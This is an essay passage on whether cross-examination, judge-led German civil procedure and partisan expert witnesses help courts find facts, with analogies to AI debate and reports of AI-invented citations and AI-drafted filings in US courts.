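Cross-examination can make adults less accurate too. In *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony* (Valentine and Maras, 2011), 22 students watched a video of a staged theft. Four weeks later, a trainee barrister tried to get them to change their accounts on four points. Nearly three-quarters changed at least one, and overall accuracy fell by 26%. The sample is small. The witnesses were also trying to be truthful, so the experiment measures the harm cross-examination does but not how well it exposes lies.

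Whether the judge decides better is a separate question, since she might discount answers a witness gave under pressure. Greathouse (2009), in *Does Cross-Examination Help Jurors Detect Deception?*, filmed witnesses who lied or told the truth about a theft. The witnesses underwent a traditional cross-examination, one based on research into lie detection, or none. The type of cross-examination did not affect mock jurors' judgments of who was truthful.

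Greathouse also describes a more encouraging 1979 experiment by Wells, Lindsay and Ferguson on honest but sometimes mistaken eyewitnesses. After leading questions, jurors believed 84% of the accurate witnesses and 73% of the mistaken ones. After open questions, they believed more of the mistaken witnesses (86%) than the accurate ones (76%). But in a later experiment where practicing lawyers did the questioning, jurors rated the defendant's guilt about the same whether the witness was accurate or mistaken.

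Later studies mostly report similar results. In *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony* (Lebensfeld and Smalarz, 2022), some witnesses were told, after picking someone from a lineup, that they had chosen correctly. Under cross-examination, most witnesses admitted that such feedback might have affected some or all of their memories. But the 128 people who judged the testimony were no better at telling accurate witnesses from mistaken ones after watching the cross-examination. *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* reports a similar failure with 192 mock jurors and expert evidence from an intelligence test.

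Questioning does produce some useful information. *That's not what you said the first time* found that people who contradicted themselves more when recalling a list were less accurate even about the items they recalled consistently. But someone has to recognize what a contradiction or admission means. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* argues that cross-examination can catch eyewitness errors only if lawyers and jurors both know what causes them and jurors can apply that knowledge to the case. AI could easily give both lawyers this knowledge, but that alone would not help the jurors.

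### Rights of reply and questions from the judge

Fluet and Lanzi conclude that a court should allow cross-examination only if it is combined with a reply or a substitute for one, such as questioning by the judge. Equal AI assistance therefore has to help the witness's side defend an answer as well as help the opponent attack it. For example, a café owner who sounds evasive about Tuesday's phone call needs the chance to produce the request for a repair quote.

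The judge's own questions can serve the same purpose if she knows what to ask. But she may never have heard about the phone call, or may not realize that an innocent explanation is likely. An AI tool that flags questions the plumber's lawyer didn't ask could help her, even if neither party's lawyer is very good. In the American dispute over college hearings on sexual assault, one proposal was to have the accused submit questions to a neutral examiner, who would put only the most useful ones to the witness. The accused could still use what he knows to suggest questions, but he would no longer decide when the questioning stops.

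Judges can also intervene earlier. Emons and Fluet find that when presenting evidence is costly, a judge can sometimes get a better outcome by barring one party from presenting any.

The rules of an AI debate could let each debater answer a challenge before the judge decides, although extra rounds of rebuttal added nothing in one experiment. The model suggests that a reply helps the judge most when it shows whether an answer was damning or only awkward, which repeating the original argument at greater length doesn't do.

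## Judge-led fact-finding in Germany and expert witnesses hired by the parties

In German civil courts, the judge questions each witness before the lawyers do. John Langbein argued in a 1985 article, *The German Advantage in Civil Procedure*, that this practice finds facts better than the American one of leaving the evidence to the parties' lawyers. Other scholars disputed the claim for years, partly over expert witnesses. Two opposing experts who know far more than the judge are the closest human parallel to two AI debaters, and psychologists have tested how such experts behave.

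### A German lawsuit step by step

Bohlander (1998), in *The German Advantage Revisited*, describes the procedure from his experience as a German judge. Suppose the café owner sues in Germany. Her complaint has to state each fact and how she will prove it. Marcus (2005), in *Putting American Procedural Exceptionalism into a Globalized Context*, explains that she would normally do this by attaching documents and giving the names and addresses of witnesses. To support her statement that water was running at nine, she names the neighbor. The plumber has two weeks to say whether he will defend the case. He then gives his own version and attaches the text message about the old pipes. Each side hands over the documents it relies on, but neither can demand other documents as broadly as American discovery allows.

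The judge compares the two accounts before she hears anyone. Bernstein (1988), in *Whose Advantage After All?*, stresses that the judge has little freedom at this point. With a few exceptions, she has to accept any fact the parties don't dispute, even if she thinks it is false. She can call only witnesses whom a party has named, and can question them only on the facts for which that party named them. If the owner named the neighbor only to prove when the water started, the judge may not lead him to mention that he also saw the plumber photographing the sink.

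The judge does have to warn the parties about serious gaps in their cases. Bohlander gives the example of a driver who names witnesses to a collision but offers no evidence of his repair bill. Without that evidence his claim fails, so the court has no reason to hear the witnesses. By the 1990s, appeal courts expected judges to tell lawyers more or less explicitly how to fix such gaps. In one case he describes, a crucial witness testified that he knew nothing and had no idea why he was there, and the judge dismissed the claim. The appeal court reversed her decision, holding that she should have asked the witness more thoroughly whether he really knew nothing.

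At the hearing, the judge summarizes the case as she sees it and usually proposes a settlement. If the parties refuse, she hears evidence on fault before evidence on the size of the loss, so that she can stop early if the claim fails. She dictates a record of what each witness says and gives her findings and reasons in a written judgment. In all but small cases, the loser can appeal on the facts. Chambers' *Litigation 2025* (2025), a guide for practitioners, still describes the German judge as leading the proceedings and directing the taking of evidence.

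The judge has more freedom with experts. She can order an expert's report even if neither side asks for one. The code that Marcus and Bohlander discuss leaves the choice of expert to the court, and Wolf's *Legal Evidence in Germany* translates the provision. Judges pick from lists supplied by chambers of commerce and other organizations. They usually invite the parties to suggest someone, but the parties often can't agree. The expert writes a report and seldom appears in person. Either side can object to the expert or ask for a second one, though the judge may refuse. The party with the burden of proof pays in advance and can recover the money if it wins. An expert found not to have been neutral can lose the fee.

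### Langbein's case for the judge

According to *The American Advantage* (Bohlander and Gross, 1987), Langbein's argument begins with the effort wasted in American trials. An American trial happens once, so both sides have to prepare for everything that might come up, and each repeats much of the other's work. A German judge can hear the most promising witness first and stop if that settles the case. If something unexpected emerges, the side it hurts can answer at a later hearing.

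Langbein's second point was about witnesses. American lawyers usually rehearse them, but he said that a German lawyer who contacts a witness out of court commits a serious ethical breach. Bohlander thinks Langbein goes too far, and that a lawyer may look for evidence as long as he doesn't try to influence anyone. But *Witness Coaching und Adversary System* (Timmerbeil, 2004) also concludes that witness coaching does not take place in German civil cases. In the earlier film experiments, witnesses who had talked to a partisan lawyer tended to slant their testimony, which gives Langbein some support.

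The third point was that German experts assist the judge and build a reputation with judges, who decide whether to use them again, whereas American experts depend on being useful to the lawyers who hire them.

In a later history of the English criminal trial, Langbein added that party control favors the richer side, which can pay for better lawyers and a longer investigation. He called this the wealth effect. Cheap AI search should reduce it, since the café owner could go through records as thoroughly as an insurance company. The company could still afford better people to direct the search. German judges also reduce this advantage by giving warnings that partly make up for a weaker lawyer.

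### What the critics said he left out

Ronald Allen and three co-authors replied in 1988 that Langbein had too little data for his conclusions. Bohlander judges their objections against his own practice and largely agrees with the main one, that a German court is bound by the facts the parties put forward and therefore finds only a "formal truth". Bernstein calls the investigating civil judge a "chimera" and describes fact-gathering as a joint task of the court, the parties and their lawyers. Bohlander adds that a judge who began searching for documents nobody had mentioned might face a motion to remove her for bias.

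German lawyers also do little searching for evidence. Langbein said that they don't usually look for evidence their clients don't know about, and Bohlander never saw one do it in his time as a judge. They wait for the court to tell them if it needs more, then ask the client to look for it. So in an ordinary German case, it may be that no professional ever searches for the plumber's photograph or the water-meter readings. An AI search tool could add more in such a system than in the American one, where both sides already pay people to search.

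Allen and colleagues also doubted that a judge could know which facts would decide a case before hearing the evidence, and thought that an active judge would prejudge it. Bohlander answers that the judge can work out from the burden of proof which facts each side needs, though he accepts that the judge's view of the case may change. Allen and colleagues' most concrete evidence was Caesar-Wolf's study of how German judges dictate testimony for the record, which they took to show that judges can distort what a witness said or steer him towards the version they expect. Bohlander admits that judges polish the wording, often to spare a witness embarrassment. The law requires the court to read or play the record back so that the witness and parties can correct it, but he says they usually waive that right.

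Gross is less worried about prejudgment. He points out that we expect doctors to be skeptical about their first diagnosis, and that a judge who runs the inquiry may be better able to test her first guess than one who only listens. If so, accuracy depends heavily on how a country selects and trains its judges. An AI assistant could easily supplement that training by reminding the judge to look for evidence against her current theory, but the experiments on experts described below suggest that such reminders do little.

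Some defenders of American procedure argued instead that American culture rules out German methods. Langbein (1997), in *Cultural Chauvinism in Comparative Law*, replied that appeals to culture hide the American system's faults. This exchange is about whether a country could adopt German procedure, not whether that procedure finds the truth.

### Why nobody knows which courts are more accurate

Gross accepts that German litigation is cheaper and faster, but he doesn't accept that anyone has shown it to be more accurate. We can measure a lawsuit's cost and length, but we can rarely check the verdict against what really happened. He also rejects the law-student experiments as a substitute, because each system relies on trained professionals, and students lack both an American trial lawyer's skill at building a case and a German judge's experience of finding facts.

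Even if researchers could check verdicts, they would still have to account for the cases that end without one. Allen and colleagues pointed out that about 90% of American civil cases settle. Suppose two countries each have 900 clear disputes and 100 close ones, and judges in both are right in 95% of the clear disputes and 60% of the close ones. In the first country all the clear disputes settle, so the judges decide only the close ones and get 40% of them wrong. In the second country every dispute goes to judgment, and the judges get 85 of 1,000 wrong, or 8.5%. The first country's error rate is almost five times as high, although its judges are just as good. To compare the systems fairly, researchers would also have to know whether the settlements gave people what they were owed.

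In *A Comparative Law Experiment*, Murray (1998) had Harvard students try the same simulated car accident under American and German procedure. The witnesses and fact-finders were the same in both trials, but the teams of lawyers were different. Under the American rules the lawyers started with a full file of depositions and reports, while under the German rules they had only their own client's material and public records. Murray says that one simple case can't show that either system has an advantage. The fact-finders had also already heard the case when they tried it the second time.

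Gross thinks German courts are probably more consistent, since professional judges give written reasons and appeal courts review the facts. Consistency is necessary for high accuracy but doesn't guarantee it, because a court can make the same mistake every time. This is also a reason to be cautious about AI judges or assistants that always answer a given question the same way.

Gross calls the claim that opponents find more evidence than a neutral investigator "plausible, but unproven". He also notes that when the parties control fact-finding, there is no systematic way to obtain evidence that neither side expects to benefit from. Equal AI assistance would not fill that gap, because each assistant would look for evidence that helps its own side.

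### Experts who score higher for the side that hired them

We know more about experts, because researchers can give several of them the same file. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess sex offenders. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes the deception. The researchers offered experts from 15 states free training on two risk-assessment tools if they would return to score case files for $100 each. Three weeks later, a retired lawyer met each expert for 15 minutes. He told half of them he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defense. Everyone then scored the same three real case files, with identifying details removed, and some scored a fourth. Only four participants guessed that the lawyer's case was not real.

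One tool, the PCL-R, measures psychopathic traits and leaves much to the expert's judgment. Experts who thought they worked for the prosecution scored the same offenders about three points higher on it than those who thought they worked for the defense. A score of 30 or more is usually treated as a sign of danger, so three points can matter. The other tool, the Static-99, is more standardized, and scores on it differed less between the sides. Across both tools, the differences ranged up to 0.85 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defense expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the side had no effect.

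The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defense expert, as a court might. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution expert's PCL-R score was more than six points higher. Ordinary scoring error should produce such a gap in fewer than 3% of pairs. The experts' experience and specialty did not predict whose scores shifted toward the side that hired them. When the researchers later asked who was most vulnerable to this bias, the experts tended to name people unlike themselves. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones.

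The manipulation was weak compared with a real case, in which an expert may work with one legal team for months. The experts had just one short meeting with the lawyer and received a modest fee. *When experts disagreed, who was correct?* (Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2012) notes that the state's experts also gave much higher scores than the defense's in real cases about confining sex offenders. But the experiment was needed because field data alone can't separate drift from the way lawyers choose experts.

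The drift is usually called adversarial allegiance, and psychologists disagree about its cause. *Adversarial allegiance* (2015), a post on a forensic psychologist's blog, lists several possible causes, including loyalty to one's own group, a tendency to notice confirming evidence, and wanting to earn more money. It also reports that only some of the experts drifted. An AI model earns no fee, but once someone tells it which side it works for, it could still give too much weight to evidence for that side.

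Other experiments have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child sexual abuse case and told each of them that the defense, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court had hired them. The three groups' ratings of the child's credibility did not differ significantly, but participants assigned to the defense emphasized evidence against the child's statement more than those assigned to the alleged victim's lawyer did. This bias would not have been visible in the conclusions of their reports, but it might have influenced a judge who relied on the evidence they stressed.

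Most of these participants were not practicing experts, and they received only a few euros, so this is weaker evidence about professionals than the American experiment. Otzipka and Volbert also mention an earlier study in which letters from opposing parties produced no drift.

### Choosing the expert before the expert drifts

Lawyers can get a favorable opinion even from experts whose views don't drift toward the side that hires them. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) reports a survey of 206 American forensic psychologists about whom they would work for in death-penalty cases. About two-thirds would work for either side or the court, and one in five would refuse all such cases. Another 9% would work for the defense but not the prosecution, and they were on average the strongest opponents of the death penalty. Nobody would work only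 for the prosecution. Self-selection therefore added partisans to the pool of experts available to the defense, but not to the prosecution's.

Lawyers can also consult several experts and call the one they like best. A gap of three points with an effect size of 0.85 implies that individual experts' scores had a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If each side consulted five honest experts and called the most favorable, the two who testified would differ by about eight points on average, more than twice the gap that drift produced.

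### Two partisans or one neutral expert

These numbers also allow a rough comparison between hired experts and a German court expert. The assumptions are that neutral experts are right on average, that individual scores vary by 3.5 points, and that experts make their errors independently. If both hired experts drift, each is assumed to move 1.5 points towards the side that pays. The table gives the typical error (the root mean square).

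| What the judge relies on | Typical error in points |
|---|---|
| One neutral expert | 3.5 |
| Average of two neutral experts | 2.5 |
| Average of two opposing experts who drift equally | 2.5 |
| Average of two opposing experts, only one of whom drifts by 3 points | 2.9 |
| One of two opposing experts, picked at random | 3.8 |

A judge who averages two partisan experts does better here than one who relies on a single neutral expert, because the second opinion reduces ordinary error and the experts' drifts toward the sides that hired them cancel. The judge does worse if she picks one of the two. Murrie and colleagues didn't include a group of court-hired experts, so their experiment can't show whether the drifts would cancel. Averaging is also impossible when the question has a yes or no answer, such as whether the valve was loose.

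### Whether jurors can use an opposing expert

A 2008 experiment by the psychologists Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera found that an opposing expert made mock jurors more skeptical of expert testimony in general but no better at telling good research from bad, which is where an opposing expert should be most useful. The jurors read a trial transcript in which the quality of the research behind the defense expert's testimony varied. Some transcripts had no opposing expert, some had a standard one, and others had one who addressed the defense expert's methods. Jurors returned more guilty verdicts when there was an opposing expert, whether or not that expert discussed the methods.

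An example with invented numbers shows why general skepticism doesn't help. Suppose sound and unsound expert evidence are equally common, and jurors accept 80% of each. They are right half the time. If an opponent lowers both figures to 60%, they are still right half the time, although a sound expert now persuades fewer of them. If the opponent lowers acceptance only of unsound evidence, to 40%, they are right 70% of the time.

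The experiments by Boudreau and McCubbins gave more encouraging results, with competition between two experts improving people's decisions. Decisions improved further when the experts faced a penalty for lying or a threat of verification. Letting the experts exchange reasons also helped. These results are compatible with Levett and Kovera's because the tasks were different. Boudreau and McCubbins tested whether competition makes people tell the truth about something they know. Levett and Kovera's jurors had to decide whether a research method was sound, which takes training that most of them lacked.

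For AI debate, this suggests that an opponent helps most when she can point to something the judge can check. If the plumber's expert claims that the locking nut had been on the valve, the owner's expert can show the photograph. If the two experts disagree about how fast a brass thread wears, a judge who knows no metallurgy may just trust both less. Hired experts present themselves as impartial, while the judge in an AI debate knows that each side has been assigned an answer to defend. She can therefore allow for partisanship from the start, though that doesn't tell her which side is wrong.

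### Remedies for partisan experts

In Germany the court chooses the expert, which Bohlander believes makes bias less likely. He also says that judges who see many reports on similar questions learn which experts are good. Allen and colleagues feared that experts would become "secret judges", and complained that German judges often use stock phrases to explain why they follow an expert's opinion. Bohlander says he never felt he was giving away his decision, and that a judge who finds a report unpersuasive will send it back or appoint someone else. But a clear report can persuade a judge even when it is wrong, and without an opposing expert she may never learn of the mistake. Experts who depend on court work for their income also have an incentive to write what judges like to read. None of these writers measured how often court-appointed experts are right.

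English courts let the parties hire their own experts but control how those experts are used. Marcus explains that a court can refuse expert evidence that would be of little help, and can make opposing experts discuss the issues without lawyers or parties in the room. This can reduce fifty disputed points to the three on which the experts really disagree. In Australia, and later in England, some judges have also questioned both experts together so that each can answer the other directly, a practice lawyers call "hot-tubbing". The evidence for it is mostly that judges and lawyers who have tried it like it, which doesn't show that it makes decisions more accurate. But Fluet and Lanzi's model suggests that it is valuable for experts to be able to reply to each other immediately.

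Attempts to correct experts' thinking more directly have had little or no effect. Otzipka and Volbert had half of their participants list competing explanations in a grid and compare each piece of evidence with all of them. The grid made no significant difference to the participants' ratings or to the evidence they stressed. In earlier experiments they review, asking people to consider evidence on both sides did not reduce the drift either. Giving people alternative scenarios had no effect in one set of experiments and a very small effect in another, which appeared only when the researchers combined their data.

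Limiting the expert's discretion looks more promising, since scores on the more standardized tool differed less between the two sides. Hiding the client's identity from the expert could work even better. In the experiment by Murrie and colleagues, the two groups of experts differed only in which side they thought they worked for, so without that belief their scores should not have diverged. Human experts are hard to keep uninformed because they talk to the lawyers, but a court could easily give an AI model the file and the question without saying who wants the answer. The court would also have to prevent the parties from running the model repeatedly and submitting only the result they like best.

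### AI for the parties, the judge or both

If only the parties have AI, they can find more evidence, and finding evidence seems to be the weakest part of German procedure. The owner's assistant could work out that the water company holds her meter readings and name them as evidence in her complaint. But the judge would have to deal with the parties' longer pleadings without AI, and in Germany she would also have to point out the defects in those pleadings.

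If only the judge has AI, she can check the pleadings for gaps and test expert reports against the literature. A neutral assistant could also look for evidence that neither party wants to present, but the law may not let her use what it finds. A German judge who asked for meter readings on her own initiative would be helping one side, and the other could accuse her of bias. Her assistant would also be much like a court-appointed expert whom nobody opposes. If it misread the wear on a valve and she adopted its conclusion, her judgment would rest on that mistake.

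If the parties also have AI, they can catch such mistakes, as long as they can see what the judge's assistant told her and have time to answer. Using different models would help too. If the judge and the parties all rely on one model that misreads worn valves in one case in ten, nobody will object in those cases. If the judge uses one model and the parties another, with the same error rate but independent errors, both models will be wrong in only one case in a hundred. In practice, models trained on similar data share many errors, so the benefit would be smaller.

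The parties' tools and the judge's tool would also need different instructions. The owner's assistant should look for whatever helps her. The judge's assistant should get the file without being told which account the judge currently favors, for the same reason that an expert should not know who is paying. German law makes the party with the burden of proof pay for the court's expert in advance, and a café owner may not be able to afford that after a flood. A cheap first report from the judge's assistant would let her find out whether the full inspection is worth paying for.

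## Courts in which both sides already use AI

In late 2025 Sharion Aycock, a federal judge in Mississippi, could not find six of the court decisions that lawyers had cited to her in a contract case. Four were in briefs for the defendant and two in a brief for the plaintiff. In June 2026 she removed the lawyers on both sides. One lawyer on each side had admitted using AI, and all four lawyers had admitted never checking the citations.

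### Six missing decisions

The plaintiff, Tom Withers, says the city of Aberdeen did not pay him properly for his work. According to Law360's *All Attys In Miss. Suit DQd For Back-To-Back-To-Back AI Flubs*, the city defaulted, and in October 2025 the court awarded Withers attorney fees. The court later set the default aside. The city then asked for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial), which Withers opposed. The city also challenged his fees as unreasonable.

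The *Order to Show Cause* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, 2025) lists the missing decisions. The city's brief for summary judgment cited one of them, and its brief on the fees cited three. Withers's brief opposing summary judgment cited the other two. One of the three in the city's fees brief had a docket number containing Aycock's initials, SA, as the Withers case does, so she was probably looking for a decision of her own.

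She issued the order on her own initiative, without a complaint from either side. It required the four lawyers to bring two copies of each missing decision to a hearing. Both sides corrected their briefs before the hearing.

Mississippi Free Press' *AI hallucinations prompt Mississippi judge to boot all lawyers from case* (2026) reports that Withers's out-of-state lawyer told Judge Aycock she had drafted with AI and didn't know it could invent sources. The city's out-of-state lawyer said she had done her research with a tool that her firm had started using about 90 days before the order. Aycock found that this lawyer knew the tool was not designed for Mississippi law. Her firm's policy required lawyers to verify AI output. The two local lawyers had not reviewed the briefs filed under their names.

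Aycock barred the two out-of-state lawyers from her district for two years. The fines ranged from $1,000 for each local lawyer to $3,500 for the one who had drafted with AI, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors*. She had already canceled the trial, as Lowering the Bar's *It Was Only a Matter of Time* (2026) notes. She accused neither Withers nor the city of wrongdoing, but both lost their lawyers and their trial date. Her ruling was about the lawyers' conduct and did not decide who was right about the contract.

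### Why neither opponent objected

Withers's lawyers had a good opportunity to object, because they were responding to one of the city's briefs. Lack of time is a poor excuse. Ben Cooper, a law professor at the University of Mississippi, told Bose (2026), in *Federal judge removes attorneys from Mississippi case for irresponsible AI use*, that a lawyer can quickly check whether citations exist. The most likely explanation is that lawyers who don't check their own citations don't check their opponent's either.

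Opposing lawyers may also have had little to gain from exposing the invented decisions. One of the lawyers who cited them argued that real decisions supported the same points. Berman (2026), in *Is it OK if “Actual Authorities” Support the “Bogus” Proposition Set Out*, explains that this did not work as an excuse. But it may sometimes explain an opponent's silence, because exposing an invented decision doesn't defeat an argument that real decisions support, even if it embarrasses the other side. A lawyer who has doubts about her own brief also has a reason not to raise the subject.

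Opponents do catch invented citations in other cases. LAist's *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* (2026) reports that in August 2026, lawyers for a former Los Angeles homeowner found them in the insurer State Farm's filings. Yellowhammer News' *Bogus, possibly AI-generated citations land top Alabama prison lawyer in hot water* describes a similar complaint by the lawyer for a man suing an Alabama prison official. The judge in that case searched for each citation herself and found none of them. These cases don't show how often opponents notice invented citations, because the ones nobody notices go unreported.

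Suppose one lawyer in five never checks citations, either in her own briefs or in her opponent's. If lawyers are paired at random, an invented citation gets past the opposing lawyer 20% of the time. But careless lawyers may be more common in cheap, rushed cases, where they face each other more often. If half of their opponents are also careless, 50% of their invented citations get past the opposing lawyer, and the judge has to catch them.

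The easiest citation error to expose is a decision that doesn't exist. When a lawyer cites a real decision for something it never held, the opponent or the judge has to read the decision to find the error. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) provides 4,499 citations for testing software that looks for both kinds of error. Of these, 1,107 are faulty: some have invented cases or the wrong case name, and others misrepresent what a case decided. Reliable software of this kind would help both sides and the judge. Unlike a drafting tool, it would help most against the side with the weaker citations.

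### How many lawsuits involve AI

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a worldwide count of cases in which courts have penalized or criticized people for AI-generated errors. By April 2026 he had counted more than 1,200, about 800 of them from the United States, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). Lowering the Bar reported a total of 1,598 by early June.

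These are only the errors that somebody caught. Researchers at Stanford have tried to measure AI use more broadly by examining complaints, the documents that start lawsuits, in four state courts. They found signs of AI-assisted writing in more than a third of the 2026 civil suits they examined in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties, excluding debt collection cases, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026).

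Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* explains how researchers looked for AI use in new complaints. AI detectors look for features typical of AI prose, but these are harder to find in legal filings because lawyers use a narrow vocabulary and a lot of boilerplate. The researchers therefore calibrated their detectors on control documents and on filings in which judges had found invented citations, since AI had almost certainly written at least part of those filings. They then estimated how many new complaints looked more like the filings with invented citations than like filings from before ChatGPT.

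To illustrate calibration with a simplified example and invented numbers, suppose a detector flags 5% of filings from before ChatGPT and 85% of filings known to involve AI. If it flags 33% of this year's complaints, the estimated share written with AI is (33 − 5)/(85 − 5), or 35%.

Without calibration, one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. The calibrated estimate depends on how typical the filings with invented citations are of AI-assisted filings. The people who wrote them hadn't checked the AI's work. A lawyer who carefully rewrites an AI draft will leave fewer signs, so the true share could be well above a third. It could also be lower if legal writing has changed since 2022 for other reasons. The rise from near zero in 2022 is more certain than the exact level in 2026.

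The increase was steepest among people without lawyers. In Santa Clara, 19% of their complaints showed signs of AI in 2024 and 72% did in 2026, compared with about a third of complaints filed by lawyers, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026).

Other researchers have found lower rates in federal courts. The economists Anand Shah and Joshua Levy studied suits by people without lawyers and ran 1,600 court documents through a commercial AI detector. The share it flagged rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in 2026, according to *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026). *The New Pro Se* used cruder signs of AI writing, such as sentences of unusually even length and words that AI models favor. It found that flagged complaints rose by a net 13.9% among those people wrote from scratch and 4.3% among those on standard forms.

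The gap between 18% and 72% probably has as much to do with the detectors as with the courts. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites one test in which paraphrasing AI text cut the detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6%. It also warns that detectors disproportionately flag writing by non-native English speakers.

Complaints come only from plaintiffs, so these figures don't measure how often both sides use AI. A rough guess is possible if we assume that defendants' lawyers use it as often as plaintiffs' lawyers in Santa Clara, and that each side decides independently. When both sides have lawyers, both would use AI in 11% of cases and only one would in 44%. When a person without a lawyer sues someone who has one, both would use it in 24% of cases and only one would in 57%. By this guess, it is still much more common for only one side to use AI than for both.

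### More to read in the same time

In September 2026, three judges of a Florida appeal court called a family lawyer's motion "legally insufficient, frivolous, and untimely". *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad It’s Threatening Courts'* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes their warning that busy courts can "drown in a flood of filings". The judges said that long, confusing AI-written documents also use up the other side's time and money. The lawyer denies using AI to write court filings.

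The federal figures support the judges' concern about volume. *Pro Se Automation*, by Shah and Levy, covers about 4.6 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. People without lawyers had long filed around 11% of these cases, but their share reached 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. The number of early docket entries in their cases rose by 158%, partly because there were more of these cases, which did not end any faster. Some state judges handle more than 100 cases in a morning, according to speakers at a Stanford conference covered in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026). If the morning lasts four hours, that is an average of less than two and a half minutes per case.

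Suppose a judge has time to check ten arguments properly. The café owner and the plumber each submit five. One of the ten settles the case, and the judge recognizes it whenever she checks it, so she is always right. Then AI lets each side submit 20. If she can't tell which ones to check, she picks ten of the 40 at random, finds the decisive one a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses. She is right 62.5% of the time, even though nobody has lied and both sides have the same tool.

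This harm disappears if each side puts its best arguments first, because the judge can read the first five from each and ignore the rest. A good lawyer can usually order them this way, but the café owner may not know that the locking nut matters more than the plumber's rudeness. Limiting her to five arguments doesn't help if she picks them at random from her 20, because the judge would then see the decisive one only a quarter of the time. An assistant that told her which argument was strongest would help the judge more than one that wrote all 20 well.

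*How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* reports that Judge Braswell and many of her colleagues find cases with AI-assisted filings easier to rule on, even though there are more of them. This is compatible with the Florida complaint, because AI may make some people's confused filings clearer while making other people's already clear filings much longer.

The judge could also use AI to read faster. If a tool lets the judge in the example check all 40 arguments but misses the decisive one 10% of the time, she is right 95% of the time. Saxena reports that over 60% of federal judges have used AI at least once. Two of California's largest courts are testing a tool that drafts orders and research memos, according to LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*.

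Judges' tools make mistakes too. Bose reports that a federal judge in southern Mississippi admitted in 2025 that his staff had used AI to draft a flawed order. In California, litigants will have trouble catching such mistakes because they won't know whether the judge has used the tool on their case.

### What trials have measured

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) summarizes some controlled trials of AI in legal work. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave drafting assignments to 59 law students. Those with GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their work changed little or not at all. GPT-4 was released in March 2023, so this trial is a poor guide to current models. In a 2024 experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, 206 law students read legal complaints. AI highlighting cut their reading time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved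 neither speed nor quality.

In a 2025 trial that also looked at invented material, Schwarcz and colleagues had 127 law students do six legal tasks using OpenAI's o1-preview, a tool that draws on a legal database, or no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work. Some of the work done with o1-preview contained invented material, while students using the database tool produced about as much of it as students without AI. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and it is also well behind current models.

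Tools that draw on legal databases haven't always been reliable. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and Surani (2024) tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, although the companies had advertised their citations as free of hallucinations or said their methods avoided them. The study tested only the tools, so it doesn't show how many of the errors a lawyer would have caught.

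*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* studies a task closer to the judge's. If someone sued over a debt never responds, the court can rule for the creditor by default, but somebody still has to review the papers. In a randomized trial, people who reviewed such cases with an AI assistant were faster and more accurate. The researchers believe theirs may be the first study of people working with AI on a legal task to find large gains in both speed and accuracy. This is encouraging evidence about AI for judges, particularly since no opponent in a default case can point out what is missing.

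None of these trials had two opposing sides, so none shows how verdicts change when both sides have AI. Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026) describes a Stanford team's plan for real-world trials with the Los Angeles Superior Court. To help tenants without lawyers take part, the court will offer redesigned notices, referrals to legal help, and AI checks for errors in eviction cases. The Los Angeles trials could show what happens when a neutral source helps the weaker side, but not when both sides get the same tool.

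A direct test would use disputes with a known answer, such as Damaska's filmed crime. Researchers would give AI to neither side, to the side that is right, to the side that is wrong, or to both, and would try each of these with and without AI for the judge, for a total of eight conditions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85% between any two conditions, at the usual significance level, they would need about 900 hearings in each, or 7,200 in total. Few researchers could afford that many hearings with human lawyers and judges, but researchers could afford them if AI models played all the parts.

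### Whether common tools level the field

Dan Ho, a Stanford law professor and co-author of the study of California complaints, gives the main argument that AI narrows the gap between the two sides even when both have it. He told Focal News that AI could improve the complaints of people who would otherwise have little access to legal knowledge. A company that already employs good lawyers gains less from a competent first draft.

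David Freeman Engstrom and Jonah Gelbach argued in a 2021 law review article that legal technology would change adversarial litigation mainly by shifting costs and information, not by replacing lawyers. If they are right, it matters which side's costs fall more and who has the information the tools need.

Court results so far offer little evidence that AI helps people without lawyers win. *The New Pro Se* found that courts dismissed 61.1% of the complaints it flagged as AI-written and 53.6% of the others, and that the flagged complaints did not win more often. Levy said in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that it is still "very, very, very rare" for a litigant without a lawyer to win.

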